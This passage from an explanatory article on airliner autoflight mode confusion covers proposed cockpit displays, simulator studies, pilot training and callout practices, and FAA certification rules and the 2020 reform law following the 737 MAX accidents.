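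His design, developed for NASA, puts everything on one touch-sensitive picture. A speed scale runs down the left and an altitude scale down the right, with a side view of the route between them. One kind of icon represents pitch and another represents the engines. A pitch icon beside the speed scale means that pitch is controlling speed. If the icon moves to the altitude scale, pitch is following a path. Pilots can therefore see which of the two arrangements described in the opening section is in use without decoding a label.

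Colour shows what the pilot can do with each icon. Green modes are engaged, white ones are armed, and blue ones are available to select by touch. Modes that cannot engage don't appear, so the pilot can't press an inactive button.

Hutchins's team installed a working prototype in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center and wrote a test flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles with several traps. In one, the crew enters a cruise altitude of 33,000 feet and the controller later clears them to 37,000. Hutchins expected crews on an ordinary flight deck to be surprised when the aircraft levelled off early. The new display would show the programmed path flattening out below the selected altitude. An out-of-date cruise altitude also caused the late descent described in the opening section.

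He published these as predictions for the test, so they explain how the design should help but are not evidence that it does. He also expected some parts to work badly. He thought the picture looked cluttered and that its vertical speed control might be harder to use than the Boeing 747-400's.

### Designs based on what pilots already know

Another approach starts with the instructions pilots receive. *Developing a Pilot-Centered Autoflight Interface* (2000) recommends building the interface on users' existing mental models. The journalist Guy Norris described a Honeywell concept of this kind, which reduced the autoflight system to a set of actions and targets. The pilot would enter a controller's instruction more or less as given, instead of translating it into modes. Honeywell stressed that this was "just a concept, not even a prototype".

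Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, wrote that a handful of redesigns had removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors. He had helped develop a new autoflight interface with Daniel Boorman, and they and a colleague reported an experimental evaluation of it in 2006. He therefore knew the work directly, but also had a stake in how others judged it.

By 2021 Mumaw no longer expected manufacturers to replace the interface. His "plan B" was an extra display that airlines could add to existing aircraft. This "interpreter" uses simple graphics to show what the autoflight system is doing and will do next, and leaves the modes and original annunciations unchanged. Pilots would still have to operate the old system and would have one more display to check.

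### NASA's simulator studies

NASA has tested several displays that predict what the automation will do. *Increasing Pilots Understanding of Future Automation State* describes one that calculates the aircraft's path for the next five minutes and draws it for the crew. The calculation includes rules that pilots can't normally see, such as how the flight computer's plan interacts with limits set on the control panel. Ten airline crews took part in a simulator study of the display.

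Evans, Young and colleagues compared four new concepts with current flight decks in *Analysis of Pilot Feedback Regarding the Use of State Awareness Technologies*. The concepts covered predictions and the state of the data systems that the automation was using. The crew at Amsterdam lacked this information about the data systems their autothrottle was using.

In *Evaluation of Onboard System State and Path Awareness Technologies During Transport Operations*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues (2020) tested two displays against a flight deck modelled on the Boeing 787. One, called "Automation Does What?", helped pilots follow where the automation was taking the aircraft. The other showed which automated functions were on, addressing a gap that Sherry and Donnelly had pointed out. The researchers recorded eye movements and aircraft data, but based the comparison on guided discussion and pilots'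 comments. Pilots can judge whether a display is clear, but their opinion is weaker evidence that it would help them catch an error in time.

Mumaw and Sherry co-authored that study, and Mumaw credits several of their co-authors with helping him evaluate the interpreter display. The two projects are therefore not independent support for each other.

### Cues that pilots can feel

A pilot has to look at a mode annunciation to notice a change, but can feel a vibration while looking at something else. Sklar and Sarter tested this in a 1999 simulator study of unexpected mode changes. Pilots detected more changes and responded faster when they received a tactile cue, with or without a visual one. Other visual tasks did not make the tactile cues less effective.

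A pilot can learn from a simple vibration that the mode has changed, but not which mode is now active. The Loganair commander near Sumburgh felt the autopilot's resistance but may have mistaken its cause. Touch cues are probably best used to prompt the pilot to look at a display that explains the change.

### Changing the automation itself

A better display might have shown the crew at Bangalore sooner that their aircraft was in OPEN DESCENT. A different rule could have stopped the altitude knob from selecting that mode during a level-off. Honeywell preferred changing the rules to changing the display, and told Norris that a flight management system's functions, not its interface, made it difficult to use.

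One way to prevent automation surprises is to reduce the number of modes. Boeing researchers estimated in 2004 that a typical airliner had about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes, according to AeroSafety World (2008). Few pilots use them all, and airlines disagree about which are basic. Hutchins found that Southwest had fitted metal covers over the VNAV and LNAV buttons on its 737s. This prevents surprises from those modes, but the airline loses the precision and lighter workload they can offer.

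Clearer mode names would be a cheaper change. Boeing's VNAV SPD and VNAV PTH have similar names because the flight computer sets the targets in both. But Hutchins argues that, for a pilot, VNAV SPD has more in common with flight level change, since both use pitch to control speed. Manufacturers also use different names for modes that do the same job.

Woods and Sarter gave high priority to simplifying automatic mode changes and making them fit what pilots expect. The 2013 working group's report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, similarly recommended fewer and simpler modes in the longer term, with better training and procedures in the near term.

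Pilots also need ways to redirect the automation without switching it off. Woods and Sarter compare the usual arrangement to telling a colleague "either you do it or I'll do it". A pilot who disagrees with one part of the plan may have to take over all of it, often when things are already going wrong. Existing aircraft allow some partial steps, such as switching from VNAV to a simpler mode, but the pilot has to know how that mode will behave.

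### SAFEdeck

NASA's SAFEdeck concept combines several of these ideas in a new flight deck. In *Synergistic Allocation of Flight Expertise on the Flight Deck (SAFEdeck)*, Schutte, Goodrich and Williams describe a design in which the pilot gives all commands through the stick and throttle, rather than also using the autopilot panel and the flight computer. To have the automation follow a route, the pilot flies towards it, selects it and pulls a trigger.

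The pilot can still dial in an altitude or heading on a panel, but turning a knob only sets a marker to aim for and never changes the flight path. This design would rule out the kind of mode change suspected at Bangalore.

Motors in the stick create slots that the pilot can feel. The pilot can push forward along one slot to change altitude while the automation keeps to the route. The stick also moves with the control surfaces, which would make a growing correction by the automation easier to notice than it was on China Airlines flight 006. If the pilot applies enough force, the automation disconnects and an alert sounds.

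The pilot must make the major turns and changes of altitude by hand, with reminders from the automation. This keeps the pilot involved and in practice. If the pilot misses a planned turn onto a new airway, the automation still makes the turn and sounds a warning that takes some effort to silence. If there is no plan, it may select a connecting route itself, which could produce a new kind of surprise.

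The researchers tested a simplified version of SAFEdeck with 24 experienced pilots. Each pilot flew four simulator flights of about an hour, which let the researchers compare SAFEdeck with manual flying and with automation like that of current airliners. The pilots noticed an automation failure sooner with SAFEdeck than with the conventional automation. They also found SAFEdeck less mentally demanding than flying by hand, and preferred it to both alternatives.

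None of the pilots held an instrument rating, the qualification for flying without outside references, so they were not airline pilots. That made them less attached to current airliner controls, but also less skilled at using them. The test measured how soon they noticed a failure, not whether they noticed that working automation was in the wrong mode.

### Design rules beyond aviation

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, December 2025) offers 14 rules for any system in which people and machines share a task. Some of the examples come from aviation, but the rules apply equally to hospital equipment or AI software.

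Several of the rules extend Woods and Sarter's requirements. A display should show the goals of the current mode and the conditions under which the system will leave that mode, and it should let users predict what the system will do. Interruptions should be no more forceful than necessary, because a misleading one can do harm. Users should be able to take full control, or to do a little more or less of the work as circumstances change.

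The most demanding rule is that a display must help people see when the automation's behavior does not fit the actual situation, even if the automation cannot detect the mismatch. On the Royal Majesty, a chart showing the GPS position beside the second receiver's position would have helped the crew see it.

Jalaeian and colleagues drew on 120 articles, then revised the rules after eight practitioners had used them to assess five designs and another 13 had each assessed two technologies. This helped make the rules usable, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the rules lead to better systems.

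### Why little has reached airliners

In the 1990s Flight International reported that manufacturers would keep building basically the same flight deck design for another 15 years or so, despite research showing that the concept was flawed. That forecast was too optimistic, and in 2021 Mumaw found that the interfaces on the newest jets had still changed little.

He attributes this to economics, particularly common type ratings, certification risk and training costs. A common type rating lets a pilot fly several variants of an aircraft on one qualification. If a manufacturer changes how the modes work on a new variant, its customers may have to retrain their pilots and could lose the freedom to move them between aircraft. Boeing's efforts to avoid simulator training for the 737 MAX show how strong this pressure can be.

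Certification also makes manufacturers more cautious about redesign. A regulator has already accepted the old design, but the manufacturer has to show that a new one is safe and may face delays if the regulator disagrees. Woods and Sarter heard people defend existing designs with the argument "you approved this before".

Designers gave them other reasons too. Some had wanted to go further but had to stay compatible with an earlier aircraft or use a supplier's standard equipment. Others said they had only provided what the customer asked for. In a 1997 presentation on Airbus's approach to human factors, La Burthe complained of specialists who opposed automation "per se". His complaint does not address the criticism from Woods and Sarter, who wanted automation that worked better with its crew.

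The 737 MAX redesign addressed one hazard and did not change the autoflight modes. *Boeing's new cockpit design*, a blog post by the consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions, reports that Boeing is developing a flight deck around "explainable automation", partly because of what it learned from MCAS. The post is a second-hand account, and the design is not yet in service.

Manufacturers could also reasonably object that there is little evidence for most redesigns. Vakil tested eight pilots, the 24 pilots in the SAFEdeck study did not fly airliners, and Hutchins published only predictions. No airline could justify retraining thousands of pilots on results like these. Larger trials would help, but Woods and Sarter note that the benefits of a change are spread across the industry, so each company can argue that somebody else should pay for it.

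## Training, procedures and certification rules

Airlines can change their training and procedures much sooner than manufacturers can redesign a flight deck. Most remedies for automation surprises therefore leave the automation's logic unchanged and try to improve how pilots use it. Certification rules apply earlier and set out what a manufacturer must show about pilots before an airline can fly the aircraft.

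### Recipes and understanding

A course can teach each task as a recipe, with a fixed series of steps and the labels that should appear after them. Recipes are quick to teach, and pilots can follow them under pressure. But Mumaw and colleagues warn that training only on procedures or a few ordinary cases produces "brittle" knowledge that may not carry over to other situations.

They recommend teaching how the system works and then practising with it. For example, to prepare for a controller keeping the aircraft too high before its descent, pilots would first learn what VNAV does when the aircraft is above the planned path, how quickly the aircraft can slow down while descending, and the rule of thumb that it needs about 3 nautical miles for each 1,000 feet of descent. They would then brief the situation, fly it in a simulator and discuss what happened.

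*Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (2024) compared three ways of practising. The 45 Dutch pilots in the experiment could fly on instruments but had no airliner qualification. They all learned the same autopilot modes and practised with the same failures for two hours. Instructors told one group of 15 the causes and solutions beforehand, left a second group of 15 to work them out alone, and gave the remaining 15 two hints along the way.

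In six test flights, the pilots who received hints correctly diagnosed 74% of the failures on average, compared with 51% for those who explored alone and 49% for those who were told the answers. But the groups did about equally well on a written test, so an airline that relied on written tests could miss the difference. The pilots were tested immediately after training, so the experiment did not measure how long the benefit lasts. It also tested how pilots diagnose failures, rather than how they handle automation that is working but in the wrong mode.

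General principles can carry over between aircraft. In a 2003 NASA study, Stephen Casner taught pilots about automation in a small aeroplane and then had them try similar tasks in a jet, where they completed 77% at the first attempt. But completing a task is easier than predicting an indirect mode change, and pilots in the 737-300 study described earlier were also good at routine work.

### Measured effects on awareness

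Few strong studies have tested whether training makes airline crews more aware of what the aircraft is doing. Mumaw and colleagues found only two research programmes that had trained this awareness in airline pilots and evaluated it.

The European ESSAI project divided 32 pilots between a special course and standard training. The course used video examples, a game and two simulator sessions with detailed debriefings. Observers then scored how well crews noticed, understood and anticipated events. Only the crews who took the course improved, though the difference in pre-flight briefings arose because the crews with standard training got worse.

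Robinson (2000) came closer to measuring mode awareness. He gave eight crews one day of classroom teaching, then compared them in a simulator with 35 untrained crews. The scoring covered pilots' understanding of the modes, the aircraft's systems and its surroundings. Trained crews scored 96% for anticipating what would happen next, against 76% for the others. The published details are limited, and the score does not separate modes from systems and surroundings, so the effect on mode awareness alone is unknown.

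Telling pilots to concentrate harder is less promising. Mumaw and colleagues point out that attention can decline after as little as 15 minutes of monitoring. They also found no evidence that instructors can teach a correct pattern for scanning a modern flight deck.

### Why training time is limited

Training on automation modes competes for time with everything else a crew must practise. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance document for airlines, lists ten kinds of manual flying that US training programmes must include, among them stalls, engine failures, unreliable airspeed and bounced landings. Simulators are expensive, and crews can't carry passengers while they train in them.

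In 2001, Holt and colleagues described two trials in which airlines taught crews to discuss and resolve problems in a set order. A regional airline wrote the steps into its ordinary procedures. Crews across the fleet became better at keeping track of the situation, but the first study took four years. A larger airline had to fit its version into the usual three-day refresher course. Crews still benefited somewhat when the steps were part of their procedures, but those who learned the steps separately did worse than crews with conventional training.

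Training also can't cover what the course writers don't know. Before the Amsterdam accident, Boeing did not tell pilots in its manuals that the autothrottle relied on the left altimeter. In his human factors report on the accident, Dekker (2023) discusses automation training together with "buggy mental models", meaning faulty ideas of how the system works.

### Calling out mode changes

In a safety alert about callouts made by rote, the NTSB describes a Boeing 737 that crashed after takeoff from Douala, Cameroon. The captain called "command" because he thought he had engaged the autopilot, but it had not engaged and the aircraft kept rolling. In the eye-tracking study described earlier, most callouts also came before the pilot had looked at the mode display.

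A pilot who reads the mode label before calling it out may still not know what the mode will do. "VNAV ALT" is a correct callout for an aircraft that will not start its descent, but it helps only if one of the pilots knows that the mode has this effect. The FAA describes callouts as effective when pilots understand the mode and its effect on the flight path.

More callouts do not necessarily improve flying either. Potter (2011) taught 11 helicopter pilots to call out when they were 500, 200 and 100 feet from their target altitude. The trained pilots made more of these calls than 11 untrained pilots but missed their altitudes just as often and by as much. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

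Crews also tend to skip callouts when busy. The FAA reports that some airlines now require them only for unexpected changes, or during critical manoeuvres such as a go-around. This reduces the number of callouts, but a pilot has to notice an unexpected change before calling it out.

A more useful exchange would include a prediction. Mumaw and colleagues suggest that crews agree on what the automation should do next, which instruments will confirm it, and when the monitoring pilot should speak up. Before a VNAV descent, for example, they might agree to use vertical speed mode if the aircraft has not started down within a mile of the planned point. The monitoring pilot can then check the descent itself as well as the mode label.

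### Flying and monitoring

Airlines divide the work between a pilot flying and a pilot monitoring. Under the FAA guidance, the pilot flying remains responsible for the flight path even when the autopilot is on, and should hand over control before doing anything distracting. The pilot monitoring reports a deviation, suggests a correction if necessary, and takes control if the other pilot still does not respond. At some airlines, the pilot monitoring takes control after two unanswered challenges.

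This rule could help when one pilot has noticed a problem and the other has not. It would probably have helped less at Dubai or San Francisco, where neither pilot noticed the inactive autothrottle in time. A takeover can also leave nobody monitoring, because the pilot who had been flying may keep trying to fly.

Procedures can interfere with monitoring. The FAA describes an airline that required a passenger announcement as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, just when new altitude clearances and radio frequencies were likely. The airline dropped the announcement after realising that it distracted one pilot from the flight.

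### Simpler modes and manual flight

When VNAV does something unexpected, the crew can select vertical speed mode or fly by hand. In the FAA's examples, vertical speed mode may be enough if VNAV is not following the intended path, but if the aircraft unexpectedly turns the wrong way, pitches up and adds thrust, the pilot should disconnect both the autopilot and the autothrottle.

Airlines sometimes describe these choices as levels of automation, but the FAA discourages rigid levels because pilots can combine the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director in different ways. The Asiana pilot, for example, disconnected the autopilot but was left with an autothrottle that did not control speed. A crew that reduces automation needs to establish who or what is controlling pitch, and who or what is controlling thrust.

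Manual flight is also a safe fallback only if pilots remain good at it. In a simulator study reported by Inside Science, Casner's team tested 16 airline pilots. The pilots still handled the controls and scanned the instruments reasonably well, but they had more trouble keeping track of the next navigational step and diagnosing failed instruments. Those whose thoughts wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse at these mental tasks. The study is small, and the association does not prove that inattention caused the decline.

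In its 2022 guidance, the FAA likewise links manual flying errors in abnormal situations to weak thinking skills, citing accident and incident reports. It recommends that airlines let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand in suitable conditions. Pilots who hand-fly only the last few miles, with the aircraft already set up to land, practise controlling the aircraft but miss most of the planning.

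### What a manufacturer must show

The FAA added section 25.1302 to its standards for large aircraft in May 2013. Existing rules covered equipment, pilot qualifications and operations, but a working group had found that design could contribute to crew error and wanted explicit requirements (FAA, 2013). Europe has a rule with the same number, and EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* gives guidance on planning the certification, evaluating the design and demonstrating compliance.

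The US text, in the eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires a manufacturer to show that trained pilots can safely perform every task for which they need the equipment. In practice, the argument has four parts:

1. The controls and information are sufficient for the tasks.
2. Pilots can understand and reach them in time, and can see the effects of their own actions where safety depends on it.
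3. The equipment behaves predictably and unambiguously, and pilots can intervene.
4. As far as practicable, pilots can manage the errors that the manufacturer can reasonably expect them to make.

The fourth requirement covers mode errors, but not poor manual handling, recklessness, malice or actions under duress. The manufacturer must also consider systems in combination, which matters because many surprises arise from the interaction of two parts that each work correctly.

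Manufacturers can choose how to demonstrate all this. The FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013) describes one acceptable approach. For the fourth part, the manufacturers' association GAMA has published *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), a method in which analysts look for both wrong actions and omissions, in normal and abnormal conditions. As with the formal models described earlier, the result depends on which mistakes the analysts think of. The regulation sets no minimum share of pilots who must predict the system's behaviour correctly.

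Section 25.1329, which the FAA rewrote in 2006, deals specifically with autopilots, autothrottles and flight directors. Several of its requirements address problems from earlier sections:

| Requirement | Related case |
|---|---|
| The system must help keep the aircraft within a safe speed range and must not guide it to an unsafe speed. | Amsterdam and San Francisco |
| Pilots must be able to override the autopilot without creating a hazard. | Nagoya and Sumburgh |
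| Pilots must be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force, and overriding the autothrottle must not create a hazard. | Amsterdam |
| Displays must show active and armed modes, transitions and reversions. The position of a switch is not enough. | Bangalore |
| Labels must make the function of controls such as the vertical speed knob clear where pilots could confuse them. | Strasbourg |

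The section also requires designers to minimise confusion about how the system behaves. But a display can name every mode and still leave pilots unsure what will happen next, as the RETARD mode display did at Amsterdam. The ban on hazardous deviations from the flight path assumes that the pilot starts to correct them within a reasonable time. If the manufacturer is too optimistic about this, as Boeing was with MCAS, an unsafe design can pass.

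In its 2022 guidance, which applies once an aircraft is in service, the FAA asks airlines to teach pilots to interpret and anticipate modes, including whether pitch or thrust is controlling speed. The guidance also covers "unintended autoflight states", in which the automation does something the pilots do not want, whether or not anything has failed. The guidance is advisory, so an airline may meet the underlying training rules in another way.

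### The 2020 certification law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, after the two 737 MAX accidents. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that Congress had previously encouraged the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees. The new law still allows delegation, but it requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and to review critical new design features before delegating decisions about them.

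The law also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. They must explain how it works, how it can fail and, for autopilots and autothrottles, how the modes appear on the display. This requirement would have made it much harder for Boeing to expand MCAS without the FAA understanding the change. Other provisions require manufacturers to run formal safety management systems and the FAA to reconsider how it approves modified versions of old designs.

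The FAA has carried out some of this. In 2024 it extended its safety management rule to manufacturers and revised its rule on system safety assessments, with new guidance in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). It testified to the House that it was overseeing Boeing's new safety management system, and that Congress had extended parts of the law and added yearly training for employees with delegated authority.

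In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing still gave human factors too little weight and pilots too little say in design. In July 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* still listed the FAA's work on mandated changes as a matter for Congress to examine. As of August 2026, section 25.1302, the main rule on crew error, had not changed since 2013. The law has therefore changed who checks a manufacturer's claims about pilots more than it has changed what that rule requires the manufacturer to show.

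### Rare combinations

Critics of training as a remedy argue that no course can cover every combination of modes. The MD-11, for example, has 289 rules for vertical mode changes. Teaching them at five minutes each would take about 24 hours, and practising each of the 41,616 possible pairs for five minutes would take nearly 3,500 hours. Most pairs would not matter, but someone would have to work out which ones did.

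The FAA accepts that training cannot cover every malfunction and that airline pilots should not have to act as test pilots. Its approach is to train them to recognise the effects of a problem and intervene, even if they do not know the cause. This is a good approach to some surprises. At Dubai, for example, a pilot who always checked that the engines had responded after commanding a go-around could have caught the problem without knowing about the inactive switch.

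Intervention works less well when the right response depends on the cause. At Nagoya, disconnecting the autopilots was not enough because the crew did not know that the stabiliser had moved. Manufacturers have also sometimes relied too heavily on intervention, as Boeing did in 2004 when it judged early activations of the 737's landing mode to be safe.

### Older designs under older rules

A new certification rule does not automatically apply to aircraft already in service. Significant changes to an existing type must usually meet current standards, but the manufacturer can keep older standards for parts the change does not affect, or where compliance would be impractical or add little to safety. The FAA accepted such an exception for the 737 MAX's crew alerting system.

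The 2020 law tried to close that gap by requiring new airliner designs certified after December 2022 to have a system that ranks alerts by urgency. Two more versions of the MAX missed the deadline, and Congress exempted them. In return, Boeing had to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, and fit both to existing MAX aircraft as well. These changes address the distractions that the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews faced, but leave the older alerting system in place.

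Boeing argued that a common flight deck was safer because pilots would not have to switch between two alerting systems. This has some merit, because a control or warning that works differently on a similar aircraft can cause mode errors. But the same argument can justify keeping a poor design indefinitely, especially when a common type rating saves money.

The FAA's overseers remained concerned in 2022, when their list of management challenges included a finding that certification guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models. The FAA (2022) replied that it would improve the certification process by fully implementing the 2020 law and acting on recommendations from recent investigations.

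Regulators can also order changes to aircraft already in service, as they did for the A300 and the Saab 2000. They must first establish that the design is unsafe, and in both cases they acted only after a crew had lost control.
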